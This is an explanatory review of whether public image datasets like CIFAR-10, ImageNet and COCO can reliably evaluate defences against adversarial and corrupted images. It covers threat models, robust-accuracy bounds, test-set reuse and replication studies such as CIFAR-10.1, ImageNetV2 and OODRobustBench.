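# Can public image datasets such as ImageNet and COCO support research on new defences?

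## What does it mean to test a defence on a public dataset?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". An object detector also marks where each object is in the picture. Modern versions of both are neural networks that learn from labelled pictures. Noise, blur or heavy compression lowers their accuracy, and an attacker can often cause an error on a particular picture with changes too small for anyone to notice. A defence is a training method, a model or a preprocessing step meant to keep a vision model accurate on such degraded or manipulated images.

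To test a defence, researchers usually train a model on one part of a public dataset, attack or degrade the pictures in another part, and report the share that the model still gets right. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for classification and COCO for detection. All three have been public for more than a decade, so anyone designing a defence today can look at the test pictures, and at years of published scores on them, before starting. It is not obvious how well a good score on such familiar pictures predicts performance on unfamiliar ones.

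### The datasets and their splits

CIFAR-10 is a small dataset of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, mostly animals and vehicles. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, who created the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, distributes it as a download of roughly 163 megabytes. 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The labels for both sets are in the same files as the images, so the whole test set is public.

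ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million pictures, but in research on defences the name nearly always means the subset used in its 2012 competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the subset's size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, in 1,000 classes. The organisers published the test images without their labels, and competitors sent predictions to a server that returned a score. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organisers also limited the number of submissions so that nobody could fit a model to the test set by trial and error.

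The validation set had no such protection, because its labels are public and anyone can score a model on it as often as they like. Most papers report this score, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that they do so because the real test labels are not available. In textbook usage, a validation set is for choosing settings and a test set is for one final measurement, but ImageNet researchers use the same 50,000 pictures for both.

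ImageNet's validation pictures were collected later than its training pictures, and almost all of them come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the training pictures come from several search engines. This causes a mild distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model learns from and those it is tested on, which affects any score on the validation set. Kisel and colleagues found, for instance, that the class "canoe" consists mainly of canoes in the training set but entirely of kayaks in the validation set.

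The other quirk is that an image's label can be correct without being the only correct one. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five labelling errors, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. The usual scoring accepts a single answer, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to attacks.

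COCO is a dataset of cluttered everyday scenes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid neat, centred portraits of single objects. They collected 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects, or 7.7 objects per image compared with 3.0 in ImageNet. Detection papers generally use the 2017 split, which *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) lists as 118,000 training, 5,000 validation and about 40,000 test images. The COCO challenge page (2017) offers the training and validation annotations for download, but test results go through an evaluation server. Ramos and colleagues cite papers that use the test images, the validation images or both, so it helps to check which set a published number refers to.

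### Threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The size of the allowed change must be given as a number in the threat model, which is the stated set of limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker who can change the whole image will always succeed.

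The goal may be any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer. In the usual benchmarks it is any wrong answer.

The capability is usually a cap on how far each pixel value may move. Computers store the red, green and blue values of a pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 then lets the attacker raise or lower every one of those values by up to eight steps, all of them at once if that helps. In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, and the allowed set is

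$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10 and $4/255$ for ImageNet. They took these limits from earlier papers, whose authors had picked them so that the correct label should not change.

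The standard assumption is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

Real attackers do not have to keep each pixel value within eight steps of the original. They might put a sticker on a road sign or rotate the photo. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models with this kind of cap are "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. If they are right, a bad score is stronger evidence that a defence will fail against real attackers than a good score is that it will work.

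Given a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \in \Delta \,\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since "no change" is one of the allowed changes, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

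No test can try every change covered by the words "for all". A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under the 8/255 limit, each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so one image has up to $17^{3072}$ versions, or about $10^{3780}$. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

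An attack is a cleverer search through the same space, usually one that follows the model's own gradients towards a mistake. When the search finds a misclassified version, the matter is settled and the image counts as lost. When it finds none, the image counts as correct, though a better search might still have broken it. Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 untouched images right and an attack breaks 3,000 of those. The paper reports 60%. If somebody later breaks another 500, the figure becomes 55%, and the true value may be lower still. So every attack gives an upper bound,

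$$R(f) \le R_{\text{attack}}(f),$$

and a weak attack gives a loose one. Combining attacks, and counting an image as lost when any of them succeeds, can only tighten the bound. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test, works on this plan. Mathematical certificates approach from the other side and give lower bounds, but according to Croce and colleagues these often fall far short of the true value.

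Tests on common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, are simpler because there is no attacker, so the researcher doesn't have to show that the defence holds against every change an attacker could make. The researcher damages the test images in set ways and averages the model's accuracy over types and severities of damage.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems,

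$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The inner problem is the attack. Starting from a random point within the limit, the program computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed, and repeats. The outer problem is ordinary training, only on the attacked pictures in place of the clean ones. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks, which was a record at the time. The method has a known weakness, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out: models tend to overfit to the kind of change they trained on. One that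 resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody alters the background heavily.

### How much of a score is luck

Even a perfect attack on a fresh test set would leave some uncertainty, because the test images are only a sample. If a model's true robust accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independently drawn images, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

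For a score of 70% this gives the following, in percentage points.

| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 | ±2.84 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | ±1.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | ±0.90 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | ±0.40 |

The smaller sizes matter in practice, because strong attacks are slow and researchers often run them on only part of a test set.

Comparisons between two defences are somewhat better off than the table suggests, provided both face the same images. Hard pictures are hard for both models, and much of the luck cancels. Say that two models score one point apart on 10,000 shared images, and that on 10% of the images one is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.32 points, against about 0.65 if each model had its own separate sample of images. A one-point lead would mean something there and a lead of 0.3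 would not. (The formula covers classification only. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which is not a simple share of images.)

### Four ways to be misled, and why researchers still use public data

Sampling error shrinks as test sets grow. The errors that come from the data being public, or from poor testing, do not shrink in this way, and they can push a score well outside the margins above. There are four to keep apart:

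- Researchers who compare many methods on one test set and keep the winner may be selecting partly for luck on those particular images.
- Test images, or near copies of them, may sit in the training data (leakage), so that the model is partly remembering answers.
- A designer who knows which corruptions the benchmark contains can tune a defence to those and gain little on other kinds of damage.
- A weak attack leaves the upper bound on robust accuracy too high, however fresh the images are.

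The last of these is a different kind of problem from the rest. Leaked pictures and a weak attack have to be fixed separately, the first with new pictures and the second with a stronger attack.

The word "adaptive" has nearly opposite meanings in two neighbouring literatures. In research on attacks, an adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Testing against such attacks makes the reported score more trustworthy, and Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of any evaluation and think that results without it are worth very little. In research on test sets, adaptive overfitting occurs when researchers choose methods by looking at results on the same test set, which inflates the scores and makes them less trustworthy. Recht and colleagues call the resulting difference between the error on the test set and the error on the wider population of images the "adaptivity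 gap".

Despite these problems, public datasets remain the default, mostly for practical reasons. One is that many models have already been trained on them. For a 2017 contest between attacks and defences, Kurakin and colleagues chose ImageNet's classes so that entrants could work on a familiar task, reuse existing classifiers and spend their time on the adversarial part. They collected new pictures, however, to make overfitting less likely. Croce and colleagues offer more than 80 defended models that anyone can load with two lines of code, all of them for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. A researcher using a private dataset would have to retrain each rival method before comparing against it.

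The other main reason to test on a public dataset is to compare a defence with earlier work. Lin and colleagues credit the early object recognition datasets with allowing direct comparison of hundreds of algorithms. Researchers can likewise compare a new defence with earlier ones if they report results on the same images.

Public data also makes results easier to replicate, which matters more for defences than for most research because many published defences have turned out not to work. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other people to attack their CIFAR-10 network. Anyone who took up the offer could download the test images for free and check the 46% figure.

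## Does repeated use make a test set unreliable?

Anyone who can download the CIFAR-10 test images to check a published score can also use them to choose the best of twenty versions of a new model. Researchers do this openly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several well-known code releases that choose a model using the same images that determine its final score. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, scores the model on the validation set after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version.

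When a researcher tests many models and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly due to luck, so it overstates how good the model is. The size of the overstatement depends heavily on whether the researcher chose all the models before seeing any scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Take a single model and $n$ test images, each an independent draw from some large population of images. Write $\hat a$ for the model's accuracy on the test images and $a$ for its accuracy on the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits how often the two can be far apart:

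$$\Pr\big(|\hat a - a| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now take $k$ models and suppose that nobody looked at the test images while choosing them. The chance that at least one of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

$$\Pr\big(\max_i |\hat a_i - a_i| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on contest leaderboards, use this inequality as their point of comparison. To turn it into an error margin, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of being wrong that one is willing to accept, and solve for $\varepsilon$:

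$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 40{,}000 \approx 10.6$ and the margin is 0.023. So there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 scores, including the best one, lie within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, from 1.4 points for a single model to 3.0 points for a million, because it depends on that number only through its logarithm.

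This also applies to robust accuracy, as long as the attack stays fixed, because each image still counts as either right or wrong. Here $n$ is the number of images the researcher attacked. With 1,000 images instead of 10,000, the margin for 1,000 models grows from 2.3 points to 7.3. The formula also cannot correct for a weak attack, which would overstate robust accuracy even on the whole population.

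### Models chosen after seeing earlier scores

Researchers seldom fix the full list of models before testing begins. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe the usual practice as interactive, with analysts proposing new hypotheses after seeing earlier results, tuning parameters on those results, and sharing and reusing the data. A researcher tries a variant, keeps it if the test score rises, and tries another. A second group reads the paper and starts from the best-scoring model. The choice of model then depends on the test images through their effect on the scores, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the chosen model.

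In the worst case, the error can then be of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. For the same 1,000 models and 10,000 images, this is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, or about 32 percentage points, compared with 2.3 under the formula for fixed models.

Blum and Hardt show how to reach an error of this order without any knowledge of the pictures. Suppose there are two classes and the labels are hidden, but a server scores any list of answers submitted to it.

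1. Fill in $k$ answer sheets by flipping coins.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Throw away every sheet that scored below 50%.
4. For each image, give the answer that most of the remaining sheets give.

With 10,000 images, a random sheet typically scores within about half a point of 50%. The sheets left after step 3 average about 50.4%. This edge is tiny, but around 500 sheets have it on the same 10,000 images. On any one image, about 252 of the 500 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, which is enough for the majority to be right roughly 57% of the time. The final sheet therefore scores about 57% on the test set, but it would score only about 50% on new images.

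The gain in this example is 7 points rather than 32 because $\sqrt{k/n}$ leaves out a constant factor, which here is a little over 0.2. How the error grows matters more than this constant. With 10,000 sheets instead of 1,000, the vote would gain about 21 points, whereas the margin for 10,000 models fixed in advance is 2.5 points. Blum and Hardt also ran the trick on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score moved further from the truth as the number of submissions grew, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

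An analyst can fall into the same trap without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give an example that looks like ordinary data analysis. An analyst has $n$ samples with $d$ measured attributes, and every attribute is pure noise with a true average of zero. She checks whether each attribute's average in the sample is positive or negative, then adds the attributes up with matching signs, scaled so that the total has a standard deviation of 1. The true average of this total is zero. In her sample its expected average is

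$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

which for 1,000 attributes and 10,000 samples is about 0.25. She adapted to the data only once, when she put the signs together.

The standard remedy is to use fresh data for every new question, but the data must then be split among the questions. Leaderboards can also be designed to reveal less about the hidden labels. Neither safeguard has ever applied to CIFAR-10's test set or ImageNet's validation set.

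The labels of both sets are public, so a cheat could copy the answers instead of using coin flips. But over the years, thousands of honest researchers have repeatedly kept whatever scored well and combined it with other things that scored well, which is a bit like the majority vote. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ result means that they could have fooled themselves badly, though whether they did is an empirical question.

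### New images for old datasets

The most direct check is to collect new test images in the same way as the old ones and see whether models score as well on them. Recht and colleagues did this for both datasets.

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. For each class, Recht and colleagues found the 25 keywords, such as "stealth bomber" for airplanes, that account for most of its images. One researcher acted as the original student labellers, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for comparison and then picking about 9,000 unused pictures under those keywords. Another acted as the original researchers and removed unclear pictures. The team sampled from the rest to match CIFAR-10's mix of keywords and removed near copies. The resulting set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. The team ran no classifier on the pictures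 until the set was finished, so no existing model could influence the selection.

Recht and colleagues replicated ImageNet's validation set. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class. Each grid included at least six original validation images, so the researchers could compare old and new pictures by selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked a picture. The main version of the new set, ImageNetV2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, chosen so that their selection frequencies match those of the original images in the same class.

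Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the weakest from 83.3% to 67.9%. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

At first sight this looks like the damage that theory warns of. But a drop can have three causes, which Recht and colleagues separate as follows. With $L$ for the error rate, $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ for the populations behind them,

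$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first term, $L_S - L_D$, is the adaptivity gap, the effect of fitting models to the old test set. The second, $L_D - L_{D'}$, is the effect of the new images being systematically harder or easier. The third, $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$, is random sampling error, which is about one percentage point for test sets of this size and cannot explain the drops.

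A single model cannot tell the adaptivity gap from a difference in difficulty, but a whole history of models can. Later models are the product of more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning were to blame, later models should lose more, and at some point progress on the old test set should stop producing any progress on the new one. Recht and colleagues found nothing of the kind. The new accuracies lie close to a straight line,

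$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2 \quad\text{(ImageNet)},$$

in percent. A one-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet with a gain of 1.1. The rankings barely changed either. The top four CIFAR-10 models kept their exact places, and none of the 34 moved by more than four.

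The slope of 1.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracies near 100% have little room to move. In terms of errors, the best CIFAR-10 model nearly tripled its error rate (from 1.6% to 4.5%) while the weakest did not quite double its own (from 16.7% to 32.1%). A fairer scale comes from a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration. Suppose that the difficulty of images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. Under their assumptions its accuracy is

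$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the accuracy should fall by the same amount for every classifier. For the best CIFAR-10 model it falls by 0.45, for a mid-table model that went from 93.0% to 84.9% by 0.44, and for the weakest by 0.50. That is close to constant. A shift in difficulty accounts for nearly all of the pattern, and there is not much left over for a tuning effect that grows with time.

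A tuning effect that stays the same over time would be harder to spot. Recht and colleagues concede that if fitting to the test set had raised every model's score by a similar amount, the line would look the same. One of their side experiments bears on this. They mixed the CIFAR-10 test images into the training set, held out a fifth of the old training images as the new test set, retrained three models and repeated this for all five fifths. Researchers had never used those held-out images to choose between models. If years of selection had inflated the original test scores, the models should have scored lower on the held-out images, but all three did about as well as before. One scored 97.1% on the original test set and 97.2% to 97.4% on the five others. Three models are a small sample, but for these three a constant gain of several points from tuning seems very unlikely.

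### Why the new images were harder

For ImageNet, the answer depends largely on how people chose the images. Recht and colleagues built three versions of their new test set from the same pool of Flickr candidates, each using a different rule to select images based on which ones workers had ticked. All three contain correctly labelled images.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
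|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten most often selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changes the average score by 14 points, about the full range of scores among the convolutional networks that followed AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. With the easiest images, the drop disappears.

The drop of nearly 12 points in the first row is surprising, because the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 and the matched images should therefore have been about equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the drop to a statistical flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each candidate, so the measured frequency is noisy. The Flickr candidates were also generally less clear than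 the pictures in ImageNet. When eight out of ten workers select a picture from this weaker pool, there is a fair chance that a larger group would have selected it less often. Matching on the noisy frequency therefore fills the new set with pictures that are harder than they seem. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop. The remainder is roughly an upper limit on what fitting to the test set could have contributed, because other small differences between the two sets may account for some of it.

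It is less clear why models do worse on CIFAR-10.1, the new test set for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the old test images from the new ones, and the best got 53.1% right, barely above chance. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the models most often got wrong, and did slightly better on the new ones than on the old. Retuning one of the models for the new set raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

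### Checks that need no new dataset

Machine learning contests on Kaggle provide a natural experiment. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. The organisers use another part only once, for the final ranking. Both parts come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty cannot confound the comparison as it did with ImageNetV2.

Two studies of Kaggle contests found little evidence that reusing test data leads to substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a single contest on photo quality, and the top 50 entries scored slightly worse on the reused part of the test data than on the fresh part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues in 2019, covered more than a hundred contests. Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that comparisons between reused and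 fresh test data on Kaggle frequently show significant overfitting, citing blog posts and user forums. Those posts were presumably accurate, but people are more likely to write about a large drop in rank than about a stable one.

In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, also from 2019, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári test for the problem using only the original images. They make adversarial changes to the test images and weight the results so that the weighted error should match the ordinary error if the model is independent of the test set. A large difference suggests that the model has been fitted to those images. The method correctly detected that ImageNet models fit their training images, but it detected no such fit to the test images. It may not be sensitive enough to detect a small effect, though the result agrees with the rest of the evidence.

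### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies cover many years of a research community's work, with no control over who tuned what. Fregonara and colleagues created the problem deliberately and measured it, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small synthetic dataset called MNIST-1D, and three text tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA).

For each benchmark, the researchers took eight network designs and did 30 runs with each. In each CIFAR-10 run, they pooled all 60,000 images and drew a new training set at random. They split the remaining images, about 22,000, evenly into a validation set and a test set. Then they trained the network with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed. From these 30 trained networks, they picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The gap between the two networks' test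 scores is the inflation that comes from tuning on the test set.

| Benchmark | Test images or texts per run | Inflation (points) | Models overtaken, one side tuned on test | Models overtaken, all tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
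| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

On CIFAR-10 the inflation averaged about 0.12 points, roughly half the variation in a model's score from one run to the next. 116 of the 240 runs showed no inflation, nearly always because the same settings scored best on both sets. The formula for fixed models allows an error of 1.8 points with 30 models and 11,040 images, more than ten times the average inflation.

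Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen networks on CIFAR-10.1 to find out where the small gain came from. Networks tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% on CIFAR-10.1, and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%. The advantage therefore came from luck with particular images and disappeared on different ones. Picking the networks by their CIFAR-10.1 scores gave 86.55%, a gain of 0.4 points. This gain is larger than the first partly because CIFAR-10.1 is a much smaller set.

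The last two columns of the table matter most to anyone comparing methods. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. When they tuned every model on the test set, only two did, each swapping places with a neighbour whose score was almost the same. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, so the ranking barely moved and the winner never changed. Rankings become unreliable when one table of results mixes the two practices, which can easily happen when it compares a new method with numbers from older papers.

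Some of this is weaker evidence for image models than it appears from the headline figures. Of the 18 rank changes, at least 12 came from text tasks and only one came from CIFAR-10. Most of the eight CIFAR-10 networks have scores too far apart for a tenth of a point to reorder them, and the one that moved up had been 0.03 points behind the next network. As Fregonara and colleagues say, CIFAR-10 therefore can't show much about whether rankings survive. A leaderboard whose top ten methods are within half a point of each other would be a harder test.

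The search method was also random search, which picks each combination of settings without regard to earlier scores, so the test scores affect only the final choice. A person or automated search that uses each result to decide what to try next relies more heavily on the test set and might inflate the score more. Thirty combinations is also a small number to try. The one larger trial, with 100 combinations and 10,000 test examples on MNIST-1D, again gave a gap that was small compared with the variation between runs.

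### Why the worst case has not happened

The majority vote works because its answer sheets have nothing in common except their small edge on the test set, but real models have a lot in common. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in 2,145 pairs and counted how often both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on the same image. If models with these accuracies made their mistakes independently, this would happen on 62% of images. The average was 85%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

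Reusing a test set is less of a problem when the models are similar, because chance affects their scores in similar ways. If a test set happens to contain many easy pictures of dogs, all of the models' scores rise together, and picking the best model gains nothing from that. In the extreme case of 1,000 identical models, the best score is the same as any single score. The formula for fixed models ignores this overlap because it adds a separate chance of error for every model.

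Mania and colleagues calculated how many models could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with all scores within one percentage point of the truth, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 550, but it is very loose for such small probabilities. An exact calculation for models that are 75.6% accurate gives 257,397, still without using the similarity between models. Taking the 85% similarity into account multiplies this by about four. Under a stronger assumption, that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to roughly 100 million.

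These results are for models fixed in advance, but Mania and colleagues found the same similarity among models that a program chose using earlier scores. They ran an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10 and compared 20 of the candidates, which averaged 96.8% accuracy. If their mistakes were independent, the candidates would have agreed on about 94% of images, but they agreed on 97.5%.

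The number of classes matters as well. On a two-class problem, a coin-flip sheet is right on half of the images, and a slightly raised score is a useful hint about all of them. With 1,000 classes, a random sheet is right on one image in a thousand. A good score then carries very little information about any single image, and when an answer is wrong there are still 999 others to try. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $m$ classes and a moderate number of queries the error can grow no faster than about

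$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m\,n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Reaching the same error takes at least about $m$ times as many queries as with two classes. They left a gap between this limit and what their best practical method could achieve, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how large the error can get for any number of classes.

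That analysis assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the labels, but a researcher with a decent model can already guess most of them. Feldman and colleagues therefore gave their attacker the predictions of a standard ImageNet model with about 75% accuracy. The attacker could concentrate on the images where the model was least sure and choose only between its top few answers for each. With 5,000 queries, the best version of this attack raised the score by about 3 points. On a two-class problem of the same size, the coin-flip vote would gain about 7 points. Because the attack took deliberate, fairly sophisticated effort, Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do the same by accident.

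CIFAR-10's test set has stayed reliable despite repeated use, even though having only ten classes should protect it much less than ImageNet's larger number does. This suggests that the number of classes is not the main reason these test sets stay reliable.

Another explanation is how people use scores. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks the test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the old record learns very little from each check, because most attempts fail and a failure reveals almost nothing. The coin-flip vote, by contrast, uses hundreds of mediocre scores. Published research is probably closer to the first case. Recht and colleagues could not tell from their data which explanation is right, and more than one may well apply.

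### What this means for defences

The evidence on ordinary accuracy is fairly reassuring. Absolute scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet somewhat overstate accuracy on new pictures, mainly because new pictures tend to be harder, but years of reuse have done little harm to comparisons between models. Almost none of this work measured robust accuracy, so these findings may not apply to it.

Recht and colleagues included one defended model, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10.1 images falls almost exactly on the trend line of the other models. Researchers would also have to attack those images to find out whether its robust accuracy carries over.

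The main explanations for why repeated use has done little harm may not apply to defences. Mania and colleagues measured whether models make the same mistakes on clean images. Two defended models could agree on nearly all clean images and still fail on different images under attack, because an attack searches for each model's weak spots separately. Their chance successes would then overlap less, and the best score among many defences would be more likely to reflect luck. However, most strong defences are variants of adversarial training, so they may share weak spots, which would reduce this risk.

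Sampling noise is a more definite concern. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, CIFAR-10 models were about 94% accurate on some 11,000 test images, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points. A defence with 60% robust accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and 1.5 points if the researcher attacks only 1,000 images. The 1.5-point error is closer to that of RTE, the text task with the smallest test set, where the standard error is about 2 points and tuning on the test set added between 1.3 and 2.8 points. The figure of 0.08 to 0.18 points is therefore probably too low for defences, particularly those tuned on a small subset of images.

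Researchers also reuse attacks. A person who tries fifty versions of a defence against the same attack and keeps the best may choose one that happens to make that attack fail, even though a different attack would break it. The formulas above don't cover this problem because they include the attack in the definition of the score, and testing on new images wouldn't reveal it either.

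## Do gains in robust accuracy hold on new images?

To find out whether robust accuracy carries over to new images, researchers have to attack the new images too, because ordinary accuracy is a poor stand-in. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, compared several hundred CIFAR-10 defences on CIFAR-10.1, the replica test set built by Recht and colleagues. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 accounted for only 16% of the variation in robust accuracy on the replica, whereas robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 accounted for 99%. (These percentages are values of $R^2$, which measures how closely points follow a straight line.)

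### Attacks on the replica test sets

Croce and colleagues had already made a smaller check with the downloadable models from their leaderboard. The collection then held 39 CIFAR-10 models for the usual cap on the change to each pixel value and 17 for an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes. They ran AutoAttack with unchanged limits on CIFAR-10.1, on CINIC-10 (which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes) and on a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test set. They report a "clear positive correlation" between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on the three variants, but give no coefficient.

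All of those models were ResNets or WideResNets, two closely related network designs. On the OODRobustBench project page, Li's team argues that a straight-line trend in such a narrow group is unsurprising and an unreliable basis for prediction.

Their own study covers 706 models. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves, using 20 network designs and various training settings. Of the total, 396 are CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 limit, 239 are CIFAR-10 models for an $\ell_2$ limit and 56 are ImageNet models for the 4/255 limit. Removing clearly inferior models left 557. They tested on four collections of new images for each dataset, plus 15 common corruptions at five severities.

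That comes to about 60,000 attacks on whole test sets, too many to run with AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, a white-box attack that is about 32 times faster. On the public RobustBench models, its results were generally within half a point of AutoAttack's, and the researchers switched to a stronger version for the two exceptions.

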